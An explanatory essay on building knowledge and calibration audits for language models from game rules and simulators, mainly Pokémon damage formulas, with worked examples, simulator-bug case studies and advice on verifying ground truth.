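# Game Rules and Simulators as Tests of What Language Models Know and When They Abstain

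## What does it mean to audit a model's knowledge, and why use games?

A knowledge audit tests how much a language model knows about a subject, how well its confidence tracks what it knows, and whether it declines to answer when it does not know. Such a test needs questions whose answers nobody can reasonably dispute, which are surprisingly hard to find. Games are one source. A game's mechanics are the fixed rules and formulas that turn a situation into an outcome, and for many games a program or a rule text can settle any question about them.

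In Pokémon, a series of games, creatures of various types (Water, Fire, Grass and so on) fight each other, and a type chart gives the factor by which an attack's damage is multiplied. *PokemonChat* (Cabello, Li and Chalkidis, 2023), an early audit of this kind, reproduces part of the chart, which has a factor of 2 for Electric against Water and 0.5 for Electric against Grass. For a creature with two types, the game multiplies the factors, so an Electric attack on a creature that is both Water and Grass has a factor of 2 × 0.5 = 1 and does ordinary damage. Someone who half remembers the game will say 2, because Electric beats Water, but everyone who does the calculation correctly will get 1.

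The question and its answer make up one item. The answer is the ground truth a tester uses to grade the model's reply, and the chart it comes from is the reference source. For more complicated games, the reference source is often a simulator, a program that reproduces the mechanics and computes outcomes. Players write many simulators themselves.

### Five terms

Closed-book testing means that the model answers from what it learned in training, without documents, search or tools. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the leaderboard page for a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, describes one way to distinguish answering with search from answering without it. The makers looked for questions that a model got right with a search tool but wrong without one, checked them by hand, and removed those that were easy to find through a web search.

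Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days when she gave an 80% chance of rain. A model can know a good deal and still be badly calibrated. On a corrected version of the same exam, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured nearly equal accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro (48.2%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (46.8%), but calibration errors of 49 and 32, where 0 is perfect.

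Abstention is declining to answer, either because the model does not know or because nothing could settle the question. Coverage, the share of items that a model chooses to answer, is a poor guide to how accurate those answers are. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) asked models from 2024 short questions drawn from Wikipedia. The small Llama 3.1 8B declined 83% of them and GPT-4o only 4%, but their error rates on the questions they answered were similar, at 48% and 45%.

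A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Bang and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for output that conflicts with the training data or the user's input. Under their definition, a model trained up to September 2023 that names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics is out of date but not hallucinating. The broader definition is more practical for games, because testers can check a statement against the rules but can rarely search a company's training data. Testers do need to state which version of a game each test item is about, because publishers change rules.

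Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. A model that repeats the errors in an answer key may have been trained on that key. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used the responses of 114 models to detect probable errors in the answer keys of seven benchmarks. One reward model, a model trained to score other models' answers, agreed with these suspect answers 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Contamination would explain this, but so would tuning towards the benchmark, and the responses alone are not enough to tell which occurred.

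### Marking "no such thing exists" as correct

Suppose the question is instead what a Glass-type attack does to a Water creature. Pokémon has no Glass type, so this is an unanswerable item, meaning the correct response is that no answer can be given from what is stated or exists. A tester can mark that response as correct only if they know the list of types is complete.

*On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) distinguishes two ways of reading a database. Under the open-world reading, a missing entry leaves the truth unknown, while under the closed-world reading, anything that cannot be proved from the database counts as false. In Reiter's example, a clerk who finds no entry connecting Vancouver with Toulouse on Air Canada flight 103 correctly concludes that the flight does not connect them, because the airline lists all its flights. The closed-world convention saves a lot of writing,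 because flights that do not exist far outnumber those that do.

The drawback of the closed-world reading is that it "presumes total knowledge about the domain", in Reiter's words. He also showed that it can produce contradictions. If a database records that either A or B holds but not which one, neither can be proved, so the closed-world reading treats both as false, which contradicts the record. Databases made of plain facts and simple if-then rules, such as a type chart, avoid this problem. A rule text that leaves two readings open is not that kind of database, so a tester should not treat a missing answer in it as a "no".

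Cabello and colleagues chose Pokémon partly because it is a closed world. Medicine seldom is. If no source records an interaction between two drugs, the combination may be harmless, or nobody may have studied it. One partial solution is to ask models about things that don't exist. Bang and colleagues invented names of medicines, animals and plants by splicing real ones together, checked them against a fixed list to make sure nothing by that name existed, and asked models to describe them. This method works for names, as far as the list is complete, but it doesn't help with dosage, side effects or most of what a patient would want to ask.

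### Recalling, applying, knowing that one knows, playing

Tests on games often combine four abilities into one score. The Electric question illustrates the differences between them. A model that can state the two factors has recalled the rule, but if it then adds them and answers 2.5, it has failed to apply it. A model that answers every question of this kind correctly but reports 40% confidence can recall and apply the rule but underestimates its own accuracy. A model with all three abilities may still make a poor decision, such as sending the wrong creature into the fight.

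The failure to apply recalled knowledge is well documented, at least for older models. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. But when asked to produce or edit an example of a concept they had defined correctly, the models failed 40% of the time. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that did not rhyme. More recently, *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) found that models given a game's formal rules assumed constraints that were missing from those rules and worked out the next position accordingly. Such a model may score well on the standard game and badly on a variant, which is a good reason to include variants.

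The third ability is the one an accuracy score misses altogether. Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* opens with a verse about it: "If I don't know I don't know / I think I know". To measure this ability, a tester must ask the model for a confidence level or let it abstain.

Evidence is mixed on how much playing well depends on knowing the rules. In *LongPuzzleBench*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a card stating the rules of six puzzle games. The share of rules the model could state correctly rose from 43% to 88%, but the share of levels it completed rose only from 50% to 60%. In 7 of 16 sessions, it could state every rule by the end but still left levels unsolved. In one game, which involves moving screws between holes to free boards, the model could know that a screw needs an empty hole and still fill the last one, which ends the level.

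*Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result for puzzles in which the player draws a path under hidden rules. Telling Claude Opus 5 the rules raised its score for efficiency relative to human players from 59.9 to 97.8. The score of a much smaller model, with 27 billion parameters, rose from 8.0 to 10.1. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because Ning and colleagues scored the first five levels of each game, whereas Zhang and colleagues picked puzzles in which an early mistake causes harm many moves later. But a tester cannot tell from a low win rate alone whether a model didn't know the rules or planned badly.

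A tester also should not be too generous about what counts as stating a rule. In *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), a model planned its route through a puzzle using a plausible rule about its remaining moves, but the rule contradicted some of the measurements the model had printed. Items that require an exact outcome detect this kind of error better than items that require an explanation.

### Four ways of getting the ground truth

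The alternatives to a computed answer are people, a second model, and documents.

| Source of ground truth | Cost | Typical errors | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | High, and it grows with every item | Few on simple questions, many at expert level | Partial, since experts disagree |
| A second model as judge | Low | A few per cent on plain facts, far more on hard cases | Varies with the model and the prompt |
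| Documents | Low once found | Superseded text and misreadings | Good for one fixed edition |
| Computed answer | High for the program, then close to nothing per item | One faulty rule spoils every item that uses it | Exact for a fixed version and random seed |

Humanity's Last Exam was made about as carefully as one could ask. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool. The paper that introduced it, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), describes every solution as unambiguous and easily verifiable, and the makers ran a public bug bounty before settling on the final 2,500 questions. Zhai and colleagues then had outside experts review all of them, with frontier models as a cross-check. They passed 668 (27%) as released, while 1,143 needed revision and 689 remained uncertain.

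Fewer than three quarters of the answers were wrong, because some of the faults lay in the wording of the question and about half of the answers outside the 668 were valid. Even so, faulty items can seriously distort an audit. On the text questions where Zhai and colleagues had corrected the problem or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28. Much of the model's apparent overconfidence came from faulty items. Models took part in the checking, which could have tilted the corrections towards answers that models tend to give, but human experts made the final decisions, and such a tilt would have to be very large to account for the whole change.

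Simpler question sets have fewer errors in their answer keys, but the rate varies. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) reports corrections to 5.1% of 4,308 answers in older English sets, ranging from 0.1% in one reasoning set to 13.4% in Web Questions, where many questions had several acceptable answers or answers that had changed over time. Land and Bikel traced some errors of this kind to source datasets whose labels later benchmarks had copied unchanged. Even when the key is correct, free-text answers still need human checking. *The Shared Word* (2026), a test on Dutch word puzzles, reports 18,866 distinct responses marked wrong, any of which might have been a valid alternative, and judges it infeasible to check them all.

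Using a model as the judge removes most of that labour. Bang and colleagues found that their model judge was about 96% accurate at deciding whether a short factual answer was right. Accuracy is lower on harder material. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image benchmarks, model judges missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found, and nearly all of them on one benchmark.

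Documents are often a safer source of answers. When Bang and colleagues had a model draw answers from Wikipedia passages, 97.2% of a checked sample were correct. But a tester who works from an uncorrected copy of a document will mark the right answer wrong. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tracks mistakes in EU law, Internet standards and retracted science that remain in training data after the responsible bodies have corrected them.

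When test answers are computed, most of the effort goes into the program that computes them. Ning and colleagues generated two independent implementations of each puzzle rule from the same specification, compared them over every possible path on a set of test boards, and rejected rules on which the two still disagreed. After that, a machine can list all the valid solutions to a level and will produce the same list every time. Few player-written simulators are checked this way, and checking random positions may not be enough. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) describes a game program that predicted at least 98% of states correctly and passed its verification, although it left out a rule that random play almost never triggers. The omission was enough to make it lose in serious play. A simulator used for an audit could similarly be right nearly everywhere but wrong on the rare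 interactions that make good test items.

### Four claims

The argument for auditing models with games rests on four claims, and any one of them could fail while the others stand.

1. The truth is exact. For the type chart this is hard to doubt. It is less obvious for a damage formula that players have reconstructed, or for a rule text on which referees disagree.
2. The items are cheap. A program can turn out thousands of them in a minute, but somebody has to write and check the program, and a thousand variations on one multiplication may measure little more than ten would.
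3. The items resist contamination. A tester can always generate fresh numbers. On the other hand, fans have covered popular games in enormous detail online, and a model may have met many of the finished answers as well as the rules. Having learned the rules is no fault in a closed-book test, since that is the knowledge it measures.
4. The results say something about other domains, which is the question of transfer. Cabello and colleagues warned that their own findings could not be generalised without similar studies elsewhere. The difficulty goes deeper than a shortage of studies, because the completeness that makes a game easy to mark is what medicine usually lacks, and a model that has learned to say "no such type exists" has not thereby learned what to say when nobody knows.

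## Where do the correct answers come from, and how exact are they?

Whether a game has exact answers depends on which source is authoritative. In a video game, that source is the software. If a Pokémon cartridge deals 4 points of damage, 4 is correct, even if every fan site gives 6. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, the published rules are authoritative, so a program that departs from them has a bug. For the result of a football match, people rely on the competition's official record.

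### Programs

The ideal source of correct answers about a video game is its own code, but publishers rarely release it. Players instead copy the machine code from a cartridge and convert it into a form people can read. Programmers call the result a disassembly if it lists the processor's instructions and a decompilation if it is in an ordinary programming language. Recovered code is nearly as authoritative as the game itself, though people can make mistakes in reading it.

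Most people who want an answer use a simulator. Pokémon Showdown, which volunteers maintain, lets people fight Pokémon battles in a web browser. Pokémon Showdown's *Why correct RNGs seem "wrong"* reports over 500,000 battles a day, so a mistake in a common situation should not survive for long. Players can also use a damage calculator, which a player called Honko started and Smogon, a community of competitive players, now maintains. The user describes the attacker, the defender and the conditions, and the calculator works out the possible damage. The final authority for both programs is the game cartridge. In *Pokemon Showdown Bug Reports*, the forum thread where players report faults, the developers keep a separate status for behaviour that someone must research on a cartridge before calling it a bug.

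A second simulator, the pkmn engine, is meant to reproduce the original game code and, in a separate mode, Showdown's version of it, bugs included. Pokémon games come in generations, each with somewhat different mechanics. The engine's developers are still working on the first two and have postponed the modern ones, partly because they lack good decompilations.

XMage is a Magic engine in which volunteers have programmed the cards one by one. mage-bench's *About the Project* describes a benchmark in which language models play Magic on a modified copy of XMage, which works out the consequences of every play. The engine's results are correct only insofar as they agree with the rule text.

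### Rule texts and match records

Wizards of the Coast's *Magic* (2013), that year's edition of the game's Comprehensive Rules, describes itself as "the ultimate authority for the game". Under rule 101.1, however, a card's text overrides the rules wherever it contradicts them. A tester therefore needs the exact wording of every card in a question as well as the rules.

Much of the document is definite. If one effect lets a player play an extra land this turn and another forbids playing lands, the prohibition wins. If the game enters a loop of mandatory actions that nobody can stop, it is a draw. But according to the introduction, some combinations of cards will raise questions however detailed the rules are, and readers can go to customer service for answers. The reference source should include these rulings where they exist.

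Football's counterpart is the Laws of the Game, published by the International Football Association Board. They settle some questions and leave others to the referee.

A match record gets its authority from the body that runs the competition. The record of the 1986 World Cup quarter-final credits Diego Maradona with both of Argentina's goals against England, although he knocked the first in with his hand. "Who scored Argentina's first goal?" still has one answer because the referee allowed the goal, but the record cannot show whether the referee was right. Records can also change after a match. In England's Premier League, a panel can reassign a disputed goal to another player, so an item about goalscorers needs a date.

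### How players establish a hidden formula

Before anyone had read much of the code, players ran controlled trials. The fan site Azure Heights used an emulator, a program that runs the original game on a computer, to measure how much the move Minimize helps a creature avoid attacks. Three creatures of very different speeds each used Minimize once and then faced 510 attacks. The attacks hit 65.3%, 66.3% and 66.5% of the time, which suggested that speed made no difference. The site then tested its formula on a combination it had not used to develop the formula, one use of Minimize together with one move that lowers the attacker's accuracy. The formula predicted that 44.2% of attacks would hit, which matched the hit rate in 765 trials.

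That is good experimental practice, but it can't recover exact values. Azure Heights estimated its sampling error at up to 2 or 3 percentage points and doubted some of its own results, such as one in which a fifth use of the move seemed to help more than the fourth. For a hit chance near 66%, a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus one percentage point takes about 8,600 trials. The early games store accuracy in steps of 1/256, and distinguishing adjacent steps would take well over 200,000 trials.

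Extracting data from a game's files is quicker. The files contain tables of values, often labeled with the developers' own names. In the Smogon thread *Legends*, a player who had spent weeks on Legends: Z-A's damage formula listed multipliers with names such as "DamagePerMegaAura". Such tables don't show the order in which the game applies the values or how it rounds at each step, and both can change the answer.

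Reading the code also settles these questions. For the fourth generation, a player named X-Act inferred the damage formula from results, with help from a tester who X-Act says triggered the calculation thousands of times. For the fifth, Xfr, Bond697 and Kaphotics worked from the machine code instead. Their *The Complete Damage Formula for Black & White* calls the earlier approach "tedious and prone to errors". Reading machine code is error-prone too, so they printed the instructions next to their interpretation so that anyone could correct it. The Cave of Dragonflies' *More Capture Mechanics Stuff... and Non-Stuff* (2012) reports, for example, that an analysis of the rules for catching Pokémon had missed a division by six, so the site's calculator had been giving six times the true chance of a "critical capture".

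The same post shows how an in-game test can mislead. According to the recovered code, trying to catch a Blissey with exactly 342 hit points should make the game divide by zero and freeze. The site's owner tested this with a cheat code that changed only the displayed level, so the Blissey actually had 157 hit points in battle. The game didn't freeze, which seemed to refute the reading of the code. With a Blissey that really had 342 hit points, the game froze.

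The remaining corrections come from bug reports. In *Gen 2 PS Development*, a player pointed out that Showdown allowed 64 uses of certain moves where the early games allow 61. In the same thread, someone was waiting for a cartridge test of whether a sleeping Pokémon can flinch, and another player replied with a link to the relevant lines of the disassembly. These reports depend on players noticing errors, which is much more likely for popular moves than for obscure ones.

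### Four points of damage or six?

One well-documented correction began in Smogon's format for level 5 creatures, where damage numbers are so small that a rounding error matters far more than at level 100. Two calculators disagreed, and some attacks on Showdown looked too strong. In *LC Research*, Ray Jay asked players to repeat the same attacks on a cartridge, on Showdown and in the calculators, and to post every number.

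Ray Jay and another player repeatedly had a Larvesta use the fire attack Ember on a Lillipup. All 18 recorded hits on the cartridge did 4 damage. Showdown gave mostly 6 with a few 5s, and Honko's calculator gave 6 or 7. Only the calculator of a player called masara matched the cartridge.

The fault lay in two rounding steps near the end of the calculation. The damage before these steps is 4. The game multiplies it by a random whole percentage from 85 to 100 and rounds down, which gives 4 if the percentage is 100 and 3 otherwise. It then multiplies by 1.5, because Larvesta and Ember are both of the Fire type. That turns 4 into 6 and 3 into 4.5, and the game rounds an exact half down, to 4. The correct answer is 4 with a probability of 15/16 and 6 with a probability of 1/16.

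Showdown had been rounding to the nearest whole number after the random step, so any percentage from 88 up left the damage at 4 and produced a final 6. A developer fixed this, but the next test gave almost all 5s because the program was still rounding 4.5 up. The developer found this second error only after working through the whole formula by hand. Honko then updated the calculator too.

Cartridge trials alone could have led to a different mistake. With a 1/16 chance of a 6, a run of 18 hits contains no 6 about 31% of the time, and a player who saw only that run might have concluded that the damage is always 4. Both methods were needed, because the formula gave the rare result and the cartridge trials exposed the wrong formula.

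When players in the thread moved on to attacks that strike several times, they found masara's calculator wrong in at least one case and recommended the others. Showdown dealt five hits of 5 damage each where Honko's calculator allowed only 4 or 6, and nobody had explained this by the time the thread closed. No single program had been right throughout. A tester who had used Showdown as the ground truth before the fix would have marked a model wrong for answering 4.

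### When the version changes the answer

Suppose a test item is about the chance that an ordinary attack by Persian, a fast catlike Pokémon, will be a critical hit, which does extra damage. The Cave of Dragonflies' *Battle Mechanics* gives the rules for each generation of the games, and they lead to five different answers.

| Games | Chance of a critical hit |
|---|---|
| Red, Blue and Yellow (first generation) | 57/256, about 22% |
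| Stadium (also first generation) | 47/256, about 18% |
| Second generation | 17/256, about 6.6% |
| Third to sixth generations | 1/16, or 6.25% |
| Seventh generation onwards | 1/24, about 4.2% |

Unless the item names the game, the tester can't tell whether a model that answers 1/16 lacks knowledge of the subject or has given the correct answer for a different game.

Some changes between games are much subtler. In *Damage Formula for RS... and DP*, X-Act works through an attack by Metagross on Lapras, which has one type that halves the damage and another that doubles it. The attack does 227 damage in Ruby and Sapphire. Diamond and Pearl halve 227 first, drop the fraction to get 113, and then double that to get 226. Players confirmed the new order by noticing that one attack on Lapras always did an even amount of damage.

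Games on sale at the same time can also differ. Rain multiplies the damage of Water attacks by 1.5 in the main Pokémon series, according to Bulbapedia's *Damage*, but by 1.2 in Legends: Z-A, according to the player who worked out that game's formula. A test question about this effect has at least two correct answers if it doesn't specify the game.

A new official game can make much of what players know about the mechanics uncertain. Pokémon Champions came out on 8 April 2026, and within days players in the Smogon thread *Champions Battle Mechanics Research* found that a bug present since the fifth generation was gone and that new ones had appeared. One player suspected that the developers had rewritten the battle engine from scratch, which would mean that any part of it might have changed. An ability called Unnerve, which should stop opponents from eating berries, sometimes failed, and it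 took hours of trials to narrow down when. Another player used the move Freeze-Dry about 50 times without freezing anything and concluded that its old 10% chance of freezing was gone. This is a reasonable conclusion, because with a 10% chance only about one in 200 runs of that length would produce no freezes.

A cartridge from 1998 is a much safer reference than a game that updates itself. One player in the thread believed that the engine runs on the publisher's servers. If so, players can no longer check the rules by reading the code from their own copies, and a fix can arrive before anyone has finished testing. Contributors have already had to mark some findings as "post-patch".

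The rules of Magic change with almost every new set of cards. Magic Judges, a site for the game's referees, announced editions of the rules dated 14 November 2025 and 27 February 2026. Most changes add new terms, but some alter the answer to an existing question. For example, MTG Wiki's *Comprehensive Rules/Changes* lists a correction to the rule for "impending", a way of casting certain spells at a different cost. The old wording implied that a copy of such a spell would not count as impending. The new wording removes that implication, so a model that applied the old text faithfully would now give the wrong answer.

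### When the official text and the official software disagree

In Pokémon Red, Blue and Yellow, the move Focus Energy is supposed to make critical hits more likely, but a bug makes it divide their chance by four. In the same games, some moves with a nominal accuracy of 100% miss once in 256 attempts. A model that says Focus Energy raises the chance of a critical hit has described the move's intended effect, not its actual one. A test can fairly cover either, but each question has to specify which.

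Official descriptions can also be merely unclear. In Champions, the description of Coaching, a move that strengthens an ally, does not mention that it works on an ally who is using Protect, although other descriptions state the equivalent. Players wondered whether the rule had changed, tried it, and found that it had not. A tester using a closed-world reading, which treats anything the descriptions don't state as false, would have wrongly counted "Coaching works through Protect" as false.

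### Bugs that remain

Showdown's faults are unusually well documented. *RBY & Tradebacks Bug Report Thread* opens with a list of known errors in first-generation battles, and *Mechanics Differences* marks in red the mechanics that Showdown does not yet implement. A tester can drop every item that involves one of these, but unknown errors are harder to deal with.

pkmn's developers, who have spent a lot of time comparing their engine with Showdown, judge Showdown's automatic tests inadequate for their purposes. pkmn's *Testing* explains that the tests mostly cover the latest generation and do not fix the random numbers in advance. This makes choosing a game awkward, because the old games have the best recovered code but the least coverage in Showdown's tests, while the newest games have the most coverage but the worst recovered code.

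### When the truth is a distribution

Many outcomes are random, and the correct answer is then a list of possible results and their probabilities. Larvesta's Ember does 4 or 6 damage, so "How much damage does it do?" has no single answer. A tester can instead ask for the most likely result, the largest, or the chance of a 6. Accepting any answer close to the average would let through 5, which can't happen.

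When a calculation has only sixteen equally likely random values, a program can try all of them and compute exact probabilities. Estimating them from a few hundred simulator runs would bring back the sampling error that troubled Azure Heights. According to pkmn, Showdown uses the random number generator of the fifth and sixth generations for every generation. That prevents anyone from replaying an old cartridge battle number for number, but it should not change the odds.

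### A throw-in and a handball

If a throw-in goes straight into the opponents' goal without touching anyone, Law 15 says there is no goal and the other team gets a goal kick. If it goes straight into the thrower's own goal, the opponents get a corner kick. The referee has to see what happened but doesn't have to make a judgment call, so the answers to these questions are as exact as those about a type chart.

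Handball decisions, by contrast, can require judgment. Law 12 makes it an offence to touch the ball deliberately with the hand or arm, or to touch it with an arm that has made the body "unnaturally bigger". The second offence depends on whether the player's movement in that situation justified the arm's position, and two competent referees can watch the same replay and disagree. Law 5 makes the referee's decision on the facts of play final, but a final decision can still be wrong. Scoring a model against referees' decisions would therefore measure its agreement with those particular referees.

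Handball can still be used for testing. Part of the law requires no judgement about intent or posture. A player who scores directly from the hand or arm commits an offence, even by accident. A tester can also write the judgement into the question by stating that the referee considers the touch deliberate, and then ask how play restarts. If the question omits the judgement, it becomes an unanswerable item, and the correct response is that the description doesn't settle the answer.

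The law also changes over time. An accidental handball just before a teammate scores stopped being an offence in 2021, so a test question about this has a different correct answer for the 2020 season than for today.

### Checking the reference source

These failures suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to build a test on a simulator.

1. **Fix the version.** Name the game, the patch and the release of the simulator, and put the game in the question. For a rule text, give the date of the edition.
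2. **Run two independent programs on the same inputs.** Independence is harder to get than it looks. Honko's calculator and Showdown both adopted the corrected rounding from the same discussion, and Smogon's current calculator descends from Honko's, so their agreement may only mean that they share a source. The pkmn engine in its Showdown mode is worse for this purpose, since it copies Showdown's bugs deliberately.
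3. **Examine every disagreement.** Each one is an error in at least one of the programs, or a sign that they were answering different questions. Taking a majority vote would have kept the wrong answer for Larvesta, where one calculator was right and two programs were wrong.
4. **Confirm a sample in the game.** If 300 items drawn at random all match, the error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. But a fault that affects one item in a thousand would turn up in such a sample only about a quarter of the time. It is better to draw some items from every mechanic, with extra ones for rare interactions.
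5. **Publish an error rate.** State how many items the check covered, how many were wrong and what happened to them. Readers can then judge whether a two-point gap between models means anything.

For Magic, the fourth step is to compare the engine with the rule text and judges' rulings, because there is no original program to consult.

The most thorough example of the first three steps is pkmn, a simulator project rather than a benchmark. Its developers pin a release of Showdown and rerun their tests whenever they update it. They play random battles on both engines, choosing teams and moves to trigger as many effects as possible, and compare the results. Where the results differ, they check the decompiled game code to find the correct one, and they add a permanent test for most failures. They warn that both engines may still be wrong in the same way. Comparing the engines with the actual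 cartridge code remains a long-term goal.

Benchmarks for language models have done less of this. Ning and colleagues took the second and third steps with their paired implementations of each puzzle rule. Their job was easier because a specification defined each rule and there was no older game to match. Zhai and colleagues published error figures, but for an exam that other people had already released and that involved no simulator. mage-bench warns that its analysis of the models' blunders is unreliable, but gives no error rate for the engine that decides what the cards do.

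## How is a test built from a damage formula?

A single formula calculates the damage of most attacks in Pokémon, which makes it a good basis for a first test. Some of its inputs are facts a model has to remember, such as the power of a move, and others are numbers that can be included in the question. The version below applies to the main series from the fifth generation onwards.

### The formula

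The game starts by computing a base value:

Base = ⌊⌊⌊2L/5 + 2⌋ × P × A / D⌋ / 50⌋ + 2

L is the attacker's level, P the power of the move, A the attacker's Attack and D the target's Defence. For moves the game classes as special rather than physical, A and D are Special Attack and Special Defence. The brackets mean the game drops any fraction at that point.

The innermost bracket is easy to overlook. On PokéBase, a question-and-answer site for players, someone asked whether this formula always agrees with one that rounds only at the end, and the posted answer was yes. The two agree at levels divisible by 5, but at level 52, 2L/5 is 20.8, which the game rounds down to 20, so a level 52 attacker does the same damage as a level 50 attacker with the same stats. For a power of 90, an Attack of 150 and a Defence of 100, the game's base value at level 52 is 61, while the formula that rounds only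 at the end gives 63.

The game then applies multipliers in a fixed order and rounds after each one. Xfr and colleagues give the order for the fifth generation, and Bulbapedia lists the later changes.

| Step | Multiplier | Rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Several targets | 0.75 | To nearest, halves down |
| Weather | 1.5 or 0.5, for Fire and Water moves in sun or rain | To nearest, halves down |
| Critical hit | 2 in the fifth generation, 1.5 since | Fraction dropped |
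| Random factor | A whole percentage from 85 to 100 | Fraction dropped |
| Same-type bonus | 1.5 if the move shares a type with the attacker | To nearest, halves down |
| Type effectiveness | 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 in ordinary cases | Fraction dropped |
| Burn | 0.5 if a burned attacker uses a physical move | Fraction dropped |
| Items, abilities and protective screens | Various | To nearest, halves down |

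A few moves and abilities have multipliers of their own, which a first test can avoid. The game stores the multipliers in the table's last step as fractions of 4,096, so the Life Orb, an item that players describe as adding 30%, multiplies damage by 5324/4096, slightly less than 1.3. If several such effects apply, the game combines their multipliers, rounding halves up, before applying the result to the damage. The game also raises a damage of 0 to 1, but in the fifth generation it does this before the last step, so a hit can still do no damage.

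For the same-type bonus, rounding to the nearest whole number always gives the same result as dropping the fraction, because a whole number times 1.5 ends in .0 or .5 and the game rounds halves down. The two methods can differ for attacks on several targets. In Smogon's support thread *Pokémon Showdown Damage Calculator*, a player reported that a homemade spreadsheet gave 99 to 117 damage for an attack where the calculator gave 100 to 118. The spreadsheet had cut 105 × 0.75 = 78.75 down to 78, but the game rounds it to 79. This kind of error is hard to notice because the spreadsheet was right most of the time. Dropping every fraction is correct for the fourth generation, according to Smogon's *The Complete Damage Formula for Diamond & Pearl*.

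### One attack with sixteen outcomes

Suppose a test question describes a level 50 Fire-type attacker with a Special Attack of 150. It uses Flamethrower, a Fire move with a power of 90, on a single Grass-type target with a Special Defence of 100 and 170 hit points. Fire does double damage to Grass, the hit is not critical, and no weather, item or ability affects the damage. What is the chance that the target faints?

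Pokémon Database's *Flamethrower (move)* lists the move as special, so the question has to give Special Attack and Special Defence. It can't be answered from Attack and Defence alone.

The innermost bracket equals 22. Multiplying it by 90 and 150 and dividing by 100 gives 2,970. Dividing that by 50 gives 59.4, which the game rounds down to 59. Adding 2 gives a base damage of 61.

The random percentage takes each of its 16 values with equal probability. At 85%, the 61 becomes 51.85, which the game cuts to 51. The same-type bonus turns this into 76.5, rounded down to 76, and double effectiveness makes it 152. At 100%, the 61 stays as it is, becomes 91.5 and then 91, and ends as 182. The full list is:

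152, 156, 158, 158, 162, 162, 164, 168, 168, 170, 170, 174, 176, 176, 180, 182

Seven of the 16 values are at least 170, so the chance that the target faints is 7/16, or 43.75%.

A calculator can confirm this method. PokeTools' *Damage calculator*, a website that runs Smogon's code, gives a range of 33 to 39 for a Charizard using Flamethrower on a Blastoise, with a Special Attack of 161, a Special Defence of 126 and half effectiveness. Working through the steps by hand gives a base of 52 and the same final range. Rounding the random step to the nearest whole number would also give 33 to 39, so the range alone can't confirm that the fraction should be dropped. The site also shows each of the 16 results as a percentage of Blastoise's 186 hit points: six are 18%, six are 19%, three are 20% and one is 21%. Dropping the fraction at the random step reproduces this list exactly, while rounding to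 the nearest whole number would give five results of 18% and four of 20%.

Bulbapedia's description is unclear on this point. It says to round to the nearest whole number unless otherwise specified, and it specifies nothing for the random step. A tester who followed that instruction would get 8 values out of 16 for the worked case and record 50% as the ground truth. But Bulbapedia's own example of a critical Ice Fang shows that the instruction can't apply to the random step. The lowest damage in that example is 268, which requires rounding 45.9 down to 45. Rounding up to 46 would give 276.

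### The same attack in an older game

Flamethrower has not always had a power of 90. Bulbapedia's *Flamethrower (move)* records that it was 95 up to the fifth generation. With that power and fifth-generation rules, the base is 64 and the 16 results are:

162, 164, 164, 168, 168, 170, 174, 174, 176, 180, 180, 182, 186, 186, 188, 192

Now 11 of the 16 results reach 170, so the chance is 68.75%. Changing the power by about 5% moved the answer by 25 percentage points because 170 is in the middle of the range where most of the results fall. As with Persian's critical hits, the older figure is wrong only if the item names a newer game.

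The question also needs the words "not critical", because a critical hit would always knock out this target. Critical hits became rarer in the seventh generation, so if the question left them open, the answer would fall from 47.3% in the sixth generation to 46.1% from the seventh onwards, even though Flamethrower's power is 90 in both. Naming the game in every item is therefore safest, even when the tester believes nothing relevant has changed.

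### Chance in the game and ignorance in the model

The 43.75% comes from chance in the game, so even a player who had memorised all of its code could not say whether the target will faint. A model that fully knows the mechanics should therefore answer 43.75% and be certain of that figure. Statisticians call the chance in the game aleatory uncertainty and a person's or model's ignorance epistemic uncertainty.

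A carelessly worded item can confuse randomness in the game with the model's ignorance. Suppose the tester asks "Does the target faint?" and requests a confidence level. The best possible answer is "no", with 56.25% confidence, but a model that has never encountered Flamethrower might also guess "no", with 55% confidence. Over many such items, a model that guesses this way and one that knows how to calculate the odds could both be well calibrated and report similar confidence.

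The remedy is to ask for two numbers, the chance that the target faints and the model's confidence that it has stated this chance correctly. Suppose a model assigns an 80% probability to Flamethrower's power being 90 in the game and 20% to its being 95. Its best estimate for a bet on the target fainting would be 0.8 × 43.75 + 0.2 × 68.75 = 48.75%, which is reasonable for a bet but wrong for both versions of the game. If asked for the correct figure, the model should answer 43.75% with 80% confidence. The question therefore needs to ask for the chance under the game's rules, rather than the model's own estimate of how likely the outcome is.

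The tester can instead ask for the lowest or highest possible damage. Those values don't depend on chance, so any doubt in the model's answer is about its own knowledge or arithmetic.

### Producing items in bulk

A test can use Smogon's *damage calc*, the free code package behind Showdown's calculator, to compute damage. Each call specifies a game generation, an attacker, a target and a move, and returns the possible damage values. A program called the generator selects what to ask, calls the package and turns the results into questions.

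Building a test starts with sampling situations. Random draws produce many dull items, where the answer is simply 0% or 100%. In the worked case, the knockout chance falls between those values only when the target has 153 to 182 hit points, a range of 30 values. Computing the damage range first and then picking hit points within it is more efficient. The test should still include some 0% and 100% items, or a model could gain an advantage by always guessing a chance in the middle.

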